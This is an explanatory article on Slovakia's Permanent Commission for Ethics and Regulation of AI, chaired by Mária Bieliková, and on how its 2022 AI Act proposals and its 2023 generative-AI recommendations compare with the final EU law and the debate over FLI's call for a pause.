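# Mária Bieliková and Slovakia's Permanent Commission for Ethics and Regulation of AI

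## The commission's mandate and Bieliková's role in it

The Permanent Commission for Ethics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence, or CERAI, is an independent expert body that advises Slovakia's Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization (MIRRI). The ministry set it up to consider the ethical, social and legal questions that artificial intelligence raises. English-language sources also call it a Permanent Committee or a Standing Commission. It cannot make or enforce rules, and its influence depends on the opinions it publishes. It issued an opinion on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2022 and another on generative AI in 2023.

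The computer scientist Mária Bieliková chaired the commission in 2022 and 2023, and possibly for longer. In 2020 she co-founded the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a non-profit research institute in Bratislava, which she still heads. Before that she was a professor at the Slovak University of Technology. She led a research group there on the personalised web, according to SAPIE's *Maria Bieliková*, a biography for a 2023 forum. She also ran the university's informatics faculty for four years from 2015, according to ITAPA's *Mária Bieliková*, a conference biography. She studies how people interact with computers, and in recent years has worked mainly on misinformation and its spread on the web. She also takes part in Slovak and European debates on trustworthy AI, and is a former member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In 2019 she helped found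 slovak.AI (later AIslovakIA), a platform for universities, companies and public bodies.

### From the action plan to the founding statement

The plan for a commission predates MIRRI, the ministry that carried it out. On 3 July 2019 the Slovak government approved the programme now available as MIRRI's *Action plan for the digital transformation of Slovakia for 2019–2022* (2019). The Office of the Deputy Prime Minister for Investments and Informatisation, which later became MIRRI, was responsible for monitoring it. The action plan covered measures that the state could start between the third quarter of 2019 and the end of 2022. Supporting AI was the last of its four strategic goals, after education, the data economy and public administration.

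*AI Strategies in Slovakia*, by the law firm CMS, lists a permanent commission on the ethics and regulation of AI among the plan's commitments, along with an analysis of the regulatory environment and a manual for companies that want to introduce AI. The commission was to deal with liability for damage, product safety, non-personal data and human oversight of AI applications. A separate government strategy to 2030 also gave these subjects to an interdepartmental working group, which was to adopt the main concepts.

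It is less certain when the ministry established the commission. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a 2024 survey, gives the year as 2020. Yet the CMS guide, written after the office had become a ministry, still describes the commission as planned. The ministry's Jana Novohradská referred to a "newly appointed" committee advising the ministry in *Slovakia AI Strategy* (Novohradska 2021), her slides for a webinar she gave on national AI strategies on 22 June 2021. The members had already approved their founding statement at a session on 25 May 2021.

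The ministry may have formally created the commission in 2020 and filled its seats in the following months. This is a guess that would reconcile the dates, but the commission cannot have started later than May 2021. Bieliková's appointment is even harder to date. The founding statement is signed only "the members", and the ministry's map of AI experts, which names her as chair, dates from 15 July 2022.

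The AI Act was an obvious first subject for the new body because the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, a month before the members approved their statement. Novohradska described MIRRI as the ministry coordinating the response across the Slovak public sector.

### What the commission is for

CERAI's founding statement is titled *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*, roughly "starting points and focus" of the commission. In it, the members define their task broadly, as assessing ethical, social and legal questions about the research, development, deployment and use of AI, and they exclude no sector.

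The members set themselves four kinds of work:

- opinions on ethical questions and on the regulatory framework for AI;
- background and concept papers for legislation that touches on the ethics of AI;
- raising awareness of ethics and regulation among companies, researchers and academics;
- support for organisations that face such questions, together with publicity for examples of responsible use.

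The statement includes nothing about inspecting AI systems, hearing complaints or imposing penalties. The commission's members base their areas of work partly on a statute, but neither the statute nor any minutes of their meetings appear to be public. It is therefore unknown how the ministry chooses members, how long they serve and what majority an opinion needs.

The statement is favourable to AI on the whole. The commission's members expected AI to improve public services, productivity, health care, industry, education and environmental protection, and they wanted machines to take over work that endangers human life. Their conditions were that AI processes and outputs should be transparent and "adequately explainable", should not discriminate or deepen existing prejudice and inequality, and should be socially and environmentally sustainable. People should keep control of the technology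 and their freedom to choose. The members also supported equal access to technologies that improve life, work, health care and education. In a passage reminiscent of Kant, they wrote that everyone affected by technology, from its makers to its end users, should be treated as more than a means to an end.

Few people would object to any of this, so the statement gives only a limited idea of the commission's policy. For instance, "adequately explainable" doesn't specify how much explanation a bank owes a rejected borrower. The values become specific only when the commission applies them to a particular clause of a law.

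The statement's term *trustworthy AI* has a more definite meaning. The members wrote that they were following European efforts to develop such AI, which they described as legal, ethical and robust. The term comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, on which Bieliková sat (in Slovak, the European Commission's *Etické usmernenia pre dôveryhodnú umelú inteligenciu*). A lawful system complies with existing rules. An ethical one also respects moral principles where the law gives no guidance, and a robust one is reliable enough, technically and in its social setting, to avoid causing accidental harm. The guidelines are voluntary, but the commission asked companies to follow them in its 2023 opinion and singled out transparency, privacy, fairness and human oversight as the most urgent requirements.

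### How an opinion comes about

The commission develops its opinions from discussions at its meetings, which were held monthly in 2023. CERAI's *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) began with such a discussion, prompted by open letters from AI scientists and heavy press coverage. The members drew conclusions and then voted *per rollam* (in writing, outside a meeting). The stance consists of thirteen recommendations and an explanatory report.

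For the earlier opinion, CERAI (2022), the members met on 22 February and 29 March 2022 and then voted in writing. They proposed changes to individual articles of a compromise draft of the AI Act that Slovenia had prepared during its presidency of the EU Council. The published text gives no vote count, names or dissenting views, so it does not show how the chair or any other member voted, or who drafted which point. Its positions can therefore be attributed only to the commission as a whole.

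Neither opinion is binding. In 2022 the commission wrote "we propose" and, on one point, offered an idea for consideration. It introduced the whole 2023 list as recommendations, although it often wrote that operators "must" do something. A proposal on the AI Act could become law only if the ministry included it in Slovakia's negotiating position and the other member states and the European Parliament accepted it.

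### The members

The fullest list of members comes from the ministry's map of experts, which survives in a press digest by the media-monitoring company Monitora (2022). The map, one of the commission's initiatives, was a public directory of people in Slovakia who work on the ethics or regulation of AI. Most of them did not sit on the commission, but the map lists fifteen as members.

| Member | Affiliation in July 2022 | Field |
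|---|---|---|
| Mária Bieliková (chair) | KInIT | Computer science, AI ethics |
| Ivan Kasanický (vice-chair) | Partners Group SK | Practical uses of machine learning |
| Silvia Belovičová | PKO Bank Polski | Regulation of AI in banking and payments |
| Peter Bílik | Anasoft APR | AI in manufacturing |
| Miroslav Chlipala | Bukovinský & Chlipala | Law |
| Peter Gallo | University of Prešov | AI in management |
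| Lukáš Hatala | Neuromorphics Europe | Neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI |
| Daniela Hrehová | Technical University of Košice | Engineering ethics, AI ethics |
| Tomáš Koctúr | Deutsche Telekom IT & Telecommunications | Language processing |
| Martina Le Gall Maláková | Gaia-X Hub Slovakia | Gaia-X working groups, including industry and energy |
| Juraj Podroužek | KInIT | Philosophy, ethics of technology |
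| Ľuboš Svetoň | Independent | Attitudes to AI, especially in the media |
| Erich Šašinka | EEA | AI in medicine and education |
| Martin Takáč | Comenius University | Cognitive science |
| Renáta Ujháziová | IBM Slovensko | Consulting on ethics and regulation |

Seven of the commission's fifteen members worked for companies, including a bank and a law firm, and five worked for universities or research institutes. Almost half the members of a body that advises on AI regulation therefore came from businesses that the rules could affect. This gave the commission practical knowledge and exposed it to conflicts of interest, although in both its opinions it mostly asked for stricter rules than those in the legislators' drafts.

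KInIT had less influence on the commission than the chairmanship might suggest. Seven people with KInIT posts appear on the map, but only Bieliková and Podroužek, who led the institute's team for ethics and human values, appear as commission members. Their two votes out of fifteen were not enough to pass an opinion. The institute also published positions under its own name, including one on generative AI four months after the commission's.

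The list may be incomplete, since the map was a directory of experts and not an official roll. ITAPA's *Martin Takáč* independently confirms one of the names. The OECD's profile *Jana Novohradska* lists her as a member of a Slovak "Ethical and Regulatory Board for AI", which is probably the commission, but her entry on the ministry's map does not mention a seat. If she did hold one, a ministry employee sat for a time on a body that its members call independent. People without a seat could also contribute. Ivana Budinská of the Slovak Academy of Sciences, who works on robot ethics, belonged to the commission's working groups.

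### Whether the commission still exists

There are few signs of activity after the commission's June 2023 opinion. The OECD described the commission in the present tense as one of two independent mechanisms that support the coordination of Slovak AI policy. *Juraj Podroužek* (2021), a KInIT staff profile last revised in August 2025, still describes him as a member. Neither source mentions a recent meeting or a new opinion, and web profiles are often out of date.

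More recent pages omit the commission. ITAPA's biography of Bieliková, online in July 2026, mentions her past European roles but not her chairmanship of the commission. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database of national AI policies, listed five Slovak initiatives in November 2026, none of them the commission. These omissions are weak evidence, because short biographies leave things out and the database may be incomplete.

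The government has meanwhile created other advisers. MIRRI's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády SR pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025) sets out the duties of a government plenipotentiary for AI, and its *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026) sets out those of a government council for digital transformation and AI. Neither appears to have formally replaced the commission. It is unclear whether the commission still meets in 2026 and, if so, who chairs it. Bieliková's chairmanship is certain only for 2022 and 2023.

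### The terms of the AI Act

Most of the proposals by the commission and its chair use terms from the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Both opinions predate the final law, so the article numbers they cite refer to drafts.

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the category depends largely on what a system is for. The highest category is *prohibited practices*, which the commission called "red lines" in 2022. It includes social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The next category is *high-risk systems*, which companies may sell and use only if the systems meet strict requirements. The *Stance on the Regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a KInIT text, gives human oversight and measures against bias as examples of these requirements. An annex to the Act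 lists many of the high-risk uses, so adding an entry would place a whole class of products under the requirements. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as labelling a *deep fake*, an artificial image or recording that looks or sounds authentic. Most other software that uses AI faces few obligations under the Act.

A high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale or into use. For many systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider may do the check itself and is responsible for the result. For others, including some systems that identify people by their faces, the provider needs a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments.

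## What the AI Act should ban or control: proposals of 2021 and 2022

While the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, two Slovak texts recommended changes to it. KInIT published a paper in 2021 on the European Commission's original proposal, and the Slovak commission adopted its opinion on 29 March 2022, when a newer draft was available. Both texts broadly supported the law and its list of bans, and proposed stricter rules on deepfakes. They differed most on biometric identification, the recognition of people by their faces, voices or other bodily features.

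Bieliková and Podroužek, both from KInIT, co-wrote the paper and sat on the commission. The paper's author notes already describe Bieliková as the commission's chair, so she held the post in 2021, a year before the ministry's map of experts named her.

### The KInIT paper

In *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues raised concerns in ten areas. They generally agreed with the proposed bans but wanted clearer terms and, for some bans, more evidence. They found the definition of AI too broad, particularly because it included ordinary statistical methods. They thought the list of high-risk uses was too short and wanted to add transport, the environment and the "attention economy", meaning social media and similar services that profit from the attention disinformation attracts. They also wanted providers to be required to assess ethical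 risks as part of the conformity assessment.

Few of these ideas are in the final Act. Its high-risk list covers road traffic only as critical infrastructure and leaves out the environment and the attention economy. The recitals, the law's non-binding introduction, refer to the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines, but providers have no duty to make an ethical assessment. The KInIT authors also warned that the European Commission could add new uses only within areas already on the list, so adding a new area would require a full legislative procedure lasting years. That limit is still in the Act.

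### The commission's nine points

CERAI's opinion covered only the bans and the high-risk list, apart from one point on transparency. Its members worked from the draft that Slovenia circulated on 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Some of the strict wording in the opinion comes from that draft. For example, Slovenia had already extended the ban on manipulation to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The opinion consists almost entirely of proposed wording, without reasons, so the members' arguments are mostly unknown.

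The table compares their proposals with the final Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), and with the changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Point | What the commission proposed | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A definition of "subliminal techniques" | Partly adopted: no definition, but a similar idea in the ban itself |
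| 2 | Economic harm and threats to rights, democracy or the rule of law as grounds for the ban on manipulation | Partly adopted: serious financial harm counts |
| 3 | The same grounds for the ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Partly adopted, in the same way |
| 4 | A ban on social scoring by anyone | Adopted; already in the Slovenian draft |
| 5 | No distinction between real-time and later biometric identification by police | Partly adopted: the distinction remains, but later searches often need authorisation |
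| 6 | Separate definitions of public and semi-public space | Not adopted |
| 7 | Biometric identification in semi-public spaces as high-risk | Adopted for remote identification, in every kind of space |
| 8 | Deepfake generators as high-risk, with the labelling duty kept | Partly adopted: labelling only, plus a ban on sexual deepfakes |
| 9 | Disclosure of machine-written text | Partly adopted: only some published text |

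### Manipulation, exploitation and social scoring

The Slovenian draft banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour, if physical or psychological harm was likely. A similar ban protected people vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The KInIT authors had found the first ban vague in 2021. They thought it might cover marketing algorithms whose choice of advertisements leads to discrimination, and asked for guidelines.

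The commission's members instead offered a definition: techniques that can compromise a person's ability to decide independently without the person realising it. This identifies what the ban is meant to protect, but it isn't much narrower, since plenty of ordinary advertising influences people in ways they don't notice. The ban still would not have covered such advertising unless it materially distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause harm.

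The larger change the commission wanted was for the two bans to also cover substantial economic harm and threats to fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, an app that steers people with gambling debts towards expensive loans could ruin them without causing any physical or psychological injury that a regulator could prove.

The Slovenian draft's recitals contain an argument against including economic harm, namely that EU consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause it, with or without AI. The argument is good when a shop manipulates its customers, but weaker when a delivery platform manipulates its self-employed couriers, who are not consumers.

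Threats to democracy are harder to write into a ban. A provider can test whether its product makes users lose money, but it can hardly know in advance whether a system "poses a threat" to democracy, and a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. But a campaign that manipulates a million voters may not harm any one of them, so a ban that depends on individual harm would not cover it.

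The final Act requires "significant harm", which according to its recitals includes serious damage to financial interests. It does not list threats to democracy as a separate ground. The first ban now also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The recitals exempt common advertising practices that comply with the law, which addresses much of KInIT's concern about marketing.

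The guidelines that KInIT wanted came on 4 February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The bans had taken effect two days earlier and became enforceable that August. By February 2026, no authority had announced enforcement action under them, so nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret the disputed terms.

The European Commission had proposed banning social scoring only by public authorities and those acting on their behalf. Slovenia removed that restriction, and the Slovak commission's members agreed, with little to add. The KInIT authors had described the narrower ban without asking for a wider one. Under the final Act, a private company may not, for instance, refuse people a flat because of a score based on their behaviour in an unrelated part of life. The Act still allows lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as checking whether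 a borrower can repay a loan.

### Biometric identification

The Slovenian draft prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Such a system compares people's faces with a database as they walk past. The draft made exceptions for finding victims of crime, averting serious threats and tracing people suspected of offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Slovenia had slightly lengthened the European Commission's list of exceptions and allowed others to operate the systems on behalf of the police. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch criticised the changes in *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement*.

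The KInIT authors opposed a general ban on remote biometrics, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the EU's data protection bodies had supported. They saw benefits for security at airports and sports events and feared that a ban would be a missed opportunity. They thought existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already dealt with many of the risks, and that the AI Act could handle the rest by treating these systems as high-risk or restricted. They compared the technology to showing an identity card at the entrance to a building that keeps a log. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because someone who shows a card knows about the check and can turn back, while a camera can identify people who don't know it is there.

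The commission wanted to end the distinction between real-time identification and "post" identification, in which the police search recorded footage. The Slovenian draft justified stricter rules for live systems on the grounds that they take effect quickly and leave few opportunities to check or correct a match. That difference is real, but searching recordings also threatens privacy, because it can reconstruct someone's movements over weeks or show who attended a demonstration.

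The commission redrafted the paragraphs on safeguards and prior authorisation but not the ban itself, which would still have applied only to live systems. Read literally, its text would have let the police search recordings if a court or an independent authority approved. The members may have assumed that the ban would change too, but they did not propose changing it. Their position was therefore stricter than KInIT's on police work, but they did not propose a general ban.

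Police routinely search footage in investigations, and their obvious objection is that getting a separate authorisation for each search would cause delays, for example when a child is missing. In emergencies, the Slovenian draft allowed officers to start searching without authorisation and apply for it during the search. The commission does not appear to have wanted to remove that clause.

The final Act falls between these positions. It still bans live identification by the police, with exceptions, and raises the threshold for suspects to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It classifies searches of recordings as high-risk rather than banning them outright. When the police use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of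 a suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The Act also forbids them to search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

The commission's proposal to separate public from semi-public spaces was less successful. It suggested defining a public space as one open to the public "without any social selection" and a semi-public space as one with regulated access. The Slovenian draft made no such division and treated a place as publicly accessible even if visitors needed a ticket, and the final Act also has one broad category. The split carried a risk that the members may not have intended. A football stadium would have become semi-public, so if the legislators had limited the police ban to public spaces, live identification of the crowd would have been classed as high-risk rather than banned.

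### A shopping centre that recognises faces

The ban in the Slovenian draft would not have applied to a shopping centre whose cameras compared every visitor's face with pictures of people it had excluded for theft. A shopping centre was normally a publicly accessible space under the draft, but this one would have been acting for itself and not for the police. The system would have been high-risk because the visitors had not agreed to it, and data protection law would also have applied.

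The commission's wording makes the centre hard to classify. Anyone may walk in, which suggests a public space, but it has opening hours and guards who turn people away, which suggests regulated access. If it counted as semi-public, the system would have been high-risk even if every visitor had agreed. If it counted as public, the commission's new entry would not have applied, leaving only the draft's own entry. The police would have needed prior authorisation to search the centre's recordings for a face afterwards.

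The Act in force does not ban the centre's system either. The text of the ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, leaves biometric processing for purposes other than law enforcement to Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Walking past a sign at the door is hardly explicit consent, so the centre would need another legal ground and might not find one. The Act's high-risk list does not provide one, because it covers biometric systems only where other law permits their use, as the European Commission's *Biometrics* explains.

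If the centre did find a legal ground, the system would be high-risk. The provider would have to put it through a conformity assessment, and the guards could not act on a match until two people had separately confirmed it. These duties will apply only from December 2027, whereas the ban and its exceptions already apply to a live police search in the same building.

### Deepfakes and machine-written text

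The drafts required anyone who used AI professionally to make a deepfake to label it. Mesarčík and colleagues argued that a label was not enough, because people tend to believe what they recognise and can process easily, even when told it is false. Their evidence came from research on fake news, so it supports the argument only indirectly. They also cited revenge pornography and the harassment of women, and called on society to decide which uses of deepfakes are acceptable. In 2022 the commission likewise argued that deepfake generators should be classed as high-risk and that the labelling duty should stay.

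The same software can dub a film or fake a politician's speech. Listing such software as high-risk would have required the makers of film-dubbing software to carry out a conformity assessment, while someone with a freely available model could have ignored the rules. Still, the assessment would have made commercial providers build in safeguards before selling their products, which labelling does not do.

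Deepfake generators are not on the AI Act's final list of high-risk systems. Since August 2026, companies and public bodies that publish deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works. Providers must also mark the output of their generators so that software can detect that it is artificial.

The law on sexual deepfakes now goes further than the commission asked. In April 2026, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, argued that existing rules mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms, and supported a ban on creating them. In July, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since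 2 December 2026.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system made to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks it only by making the images deliberately. There is no comparable ban on deepfakes for political deception or fraud, although KInIT had also worried about fake videos of politicians.

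In 2021, KInIT asked for rules on "text-based deepfakes". Eight months before the release of ChatGPT, the commission adopted a proposal that users of AI should disclose that a text is artificial if it would falsely appear to be human-written. The draft law did not cover private use, but the proposal would have covered a company's routine emails and product descriptions, where a notice would be of little use.

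The duty in the final Act is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an edited article without telling its readers that a machine drafted it, which the commission's wording would not have allowed. Providers must mark machine-written text so that software can detect it, unless the tool only helps with standard editing.

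### A later start for the high-risk rules

The duties for uses on the high-risk list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Legislators said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Providers of generative AI systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking the output as AI-generated.

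The delay makes an objection that KInIT raised in 2021 more important. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. KInIT criticised this "double-track effect" and proposed applying some duties to existing systems. It accepted that a provider cannot easily redo the development of a finished product, but thought the provider could still write technical documentation and report incidents. As the law stands, a face recognition system that reaches the market in 2027 can stay on sale for years under the exemption.

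### Whether the negotiators used the opinion

The commission might have been able to influence the negotiations through the ministry it advises. Juraj Čorba, an expert at the ministry, led the talks on the AI Act for Slovakia in the Council, according to the OECD's *Juraj Čorba*. There is no public evidence that he or his colleagues put forward any of the nine points.

The opinion also came late for the draft it addressed. Slovenia's presidency had ended in December 2021, and France had taken over the drafting, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records. Eighteen member states had sent written comments before Slovenia produced its text, so an idea in both the opinion and the Act could have come from many sources. Wording unique to the commission would be better evidence of influence, but the Act contains neither of its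 most distinctive contributions, the definitions of subliminal techniques and semi-public space.

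## Generative AI: the commission's case for regulation and against a pause

The commission's members adopted their second opinion on 20 June 2023, at a better moment than the first. The European Parliament had settled its position on the AI Act that month, and negotiations with the Council were entering their final stage. After the release of ChatGPT, legislators had to decide how to regulate generative AI, which the European Commission's 2021 proposal had not listed as high-risk.

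CERAI wanted binding rules for generative AI and opposed a temporary ban on training large models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, had called for such a pause in a March 2023 open letter.

### The thirteen recommendations

Most of the recommendations set duties for "operators", a word the English translation uses loosely for companies that develop or offer the systems. The first two concern access. The commission wanted clear limits on where companies may deploy generative AI and who may interact with it. Operators should protect people who face disproportionate risks to life, health or safety, above all children. The law should identify other vulnerable groups and specify how to protect them. The opinion suggests no age limit and names no group besides children.

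Operators would also have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The notice should stay visible throughout the conversation, with a warning that the output may be false or unverified. Operators and public institutions should keep teaching people what the systems can and cannot do. Operators should also make an adequate effort to keep the output diverse, objective and credible.

CERAI wanted regulators and notified bodies to know the origin and type of training data, with no exemption for trade secrets. The members objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the origin of GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside could check whether the company had used people's data without their consent. They also wanted operators to explain clearly how they process their users' data and to protect intellectual property, though they admitted that protecting it would be difficult because training data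 come from so many places. They supported software that detects protected material in a system's output, and talks between operators, rights holders and regulators.

More unusually, the commission asked for decent conditions and appropriate pay for everyone who helps to build generative AI systems. Companies reduce racist and otherwise intolerant output partly by hiring people to read and label it, and the commission objected to their use of cheap labour in poorer countries for this. It relied on press coverage of Kenyan workers who had done such work for ChatGPT. A European law on product safety is poorly suited to enforcing the recommendation, since many of these workers work for contractors outside the EU.

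The remaining recommendations concern security and supervision. Operators should meet the highest achievable standards of physical and cyber security, watch for attempted misuse and act against it. Generative AI should count as high-risk, and operators should complete a conformity assessment supervised by notified bodies. After release, operators should keep monitoring their systems and cooperate with independent audits.

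### Chatbots that seem human

The commission's main worry was anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as though it had human thoughts and feelings. The commission blamed operators' marketing as well as users. It argued that lay people can no longer tell a chatbot's output from human work. People who sense a conscience or compassion behind the words may let a chatbot influence important decisions, or even their moral views, without noticing. The commission concluded that this weakens people's autonomy, and that anyone who wants to spread disinformation or manipulate political opinion can exploit it on a large scale.

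The opinion offers little evidence. It mentions suicides after conversations with chatbots but cites only a news report about one man, and it cites a single journal article for the effect on people's decisions and moral views. It gives no evidence that a notice would help, and someone who confides in a chatbot for weeks usually knows it is a machine. Bieliková and Podroužek themselves raised a similar doubt about deepfake labels in KInIT's 2021 paper.

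Rules on design and marketing might be more effective. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that describing generative AI as if it could learn, think and decide makes its harms worse and helps large companies control the debate about regulation. The commission's explanatory report says that operators should not create the impression of a being with a conscience, but the thirteen recommendations include no such rule, for example a ban on chatbots that profess love for their users.

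CERAI also argued that users who ignore the guidelines, knowingly or through negligence, should bear part of the responsibility for the resulting harm. The same applies to people who give a chatbot private information despite a warning that the conversation is not private. Holding users responsible for disclosing private information is easier to defend, and the opinion cites Samsung engineers who had entered sensitive data into ChatGPT. Holding them responsible for ignoring the guidelines fits badly with the argument about autonomy, because people can hardly guard against an influence they don't notice. The commission did not explain how to divide the responsibility, so an operator could point to the permanent warning on the screen and blame the user.

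### How the final rules compare

The AI Act regulates the technology behind most generative AI as *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The Act does not class them as high-risk. A chatbot becomes a high-risk system only if its purpose is on the high-risk list, and even then the provider can usually assess it without a notified body.

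It is not entirely clear how far this is from what the commission wanted. In the English translation, generative AI should fall into the high-risk category "taking into consideration" its area of application, purpose and overall effect on society. This could mean that only some uses are high-risk, as in the Act. But the next recommendation requires a conformity assessment from operators in general, and the explanatory report compares it to the one planned for remote biometric identification. So the members probably wanted outside checks on all generative AI. Such a rule would have covered a recipe generator as well as GPT-4, and in 2023 notified bodies had no agreed technical standards for checking either.

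KInIT took a narrower position four months later. Its *Stance on the Regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which Bieliková signed under her own name, supports third-party audits only for models and systems intended for high-risk areas. KInIT also wanted the European Commission to supervise general-purpose models, as the Act provides. It proposed "know-your-customer" checks, in which providers verify that customers use a model as instructed. The Act does not require these checks.

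The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which it classes as having *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The risks include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

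The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out that companies may comply in another way. Pulse-Z's *Kódex správania umelej inteligencie* (2025) reports that critics of a draft complained that companies could test their own models without independent checks. The final code calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. These evaluators are the closest equivalent to the notified bodies mentioned in the commission's opinion, but the company chooses them and can release the model without their approval.

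The commission got most of what it wanted on training data. Providers must document where the data came from and how they selected them, and must give this information on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act makes no exception to this requirement for trade secrets, but the authorities must keep the information confidential. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, a requirement the commission had not requested. The summary does not have to list individual works, so a novelist may not be able to tell whether a model was trained on her books.

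Providers of free, open-source models do not have to give regulators this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, though they must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duty to notify users is weaker than the commission recommended. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to inform people by the start of the first interaction that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers do not have to keep the notice on the screen or warn that answers may be false, both of which KInIT supported in its 2023 stance.

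Other recommendations have no counterpart in the Act, which sets no minimum age for using chatbots, does not regulate the pay of people who label data, and places no duties on people who use AI privately.

### The case for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It also argued that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident the risks are manageable. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety protocols, which outside experts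 would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter has almost 32,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered several objections to a pause in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would affect only a few companies and no product already on the market. Regulators could define the pause by the amount of computation used in training, and six months would be too short for other countries to catch up. As a precedent, FLI cited scientists' halt to experiments with recombinant DNA before a conference at Asilomar set rules for them in 1975. It accepted that the necessary safety measures would take longer than six months.

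The commission dismissed the pause in one sentence, saying it was not an effective solution. It then argued that money and attention should go to research on the systems' security and social effects, not only to making them larger. It did not explain why a pause would fail, but there are obvious possible reasons. Competitors had little reason to trust one another, and no authority could have checked what each was training. The companies did not pause, which suggests that a voluntary pause was unrealistic but is little evidence of whether a compulsory one would have made AI safer.

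Although they disagreed about the pause, the commission and FLI agreed on other measures. FLI's letter also asked for new regulators, audits, certification and ways to distinguish real from synthetic content. A month after the commission's opinion, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed that notified bodies should assess general-purpose systems. Like the commission, they used remote biometric identification as the model. They argued that such systems have abilities their developers did not expect and that one flaw can spread to many sectors. The legislators adopted neither the pause nor the compulsory assessment by notified bodies.

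### Whether extreme risks crowd out present ones

CERAI welcomed the debate the letter's signatories had started but objected to sensational media coverage of artificial minds, the loss of life's meaning, the end of jobs and human extinction. It thought these stories had captured the public's imagination and could distract politicians from more pressing dangers. KInIT's stance, which Bieliková signed, likewise recommended focusing on existing risks such as bias and threats to privacy.

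The commission named the letter as an example of these threats, which is only partly fair. The letter asks whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, but it does not mention extinction, and its first question is about machines that spread propaganda and untruth. FLI described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also cited a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot, possibly the same case as in the commission's opinion.

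*Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. If so, some attention to extreme risks is justified even if it takes attention away from other subjects. We can measure how much it takes away, at least among the public.

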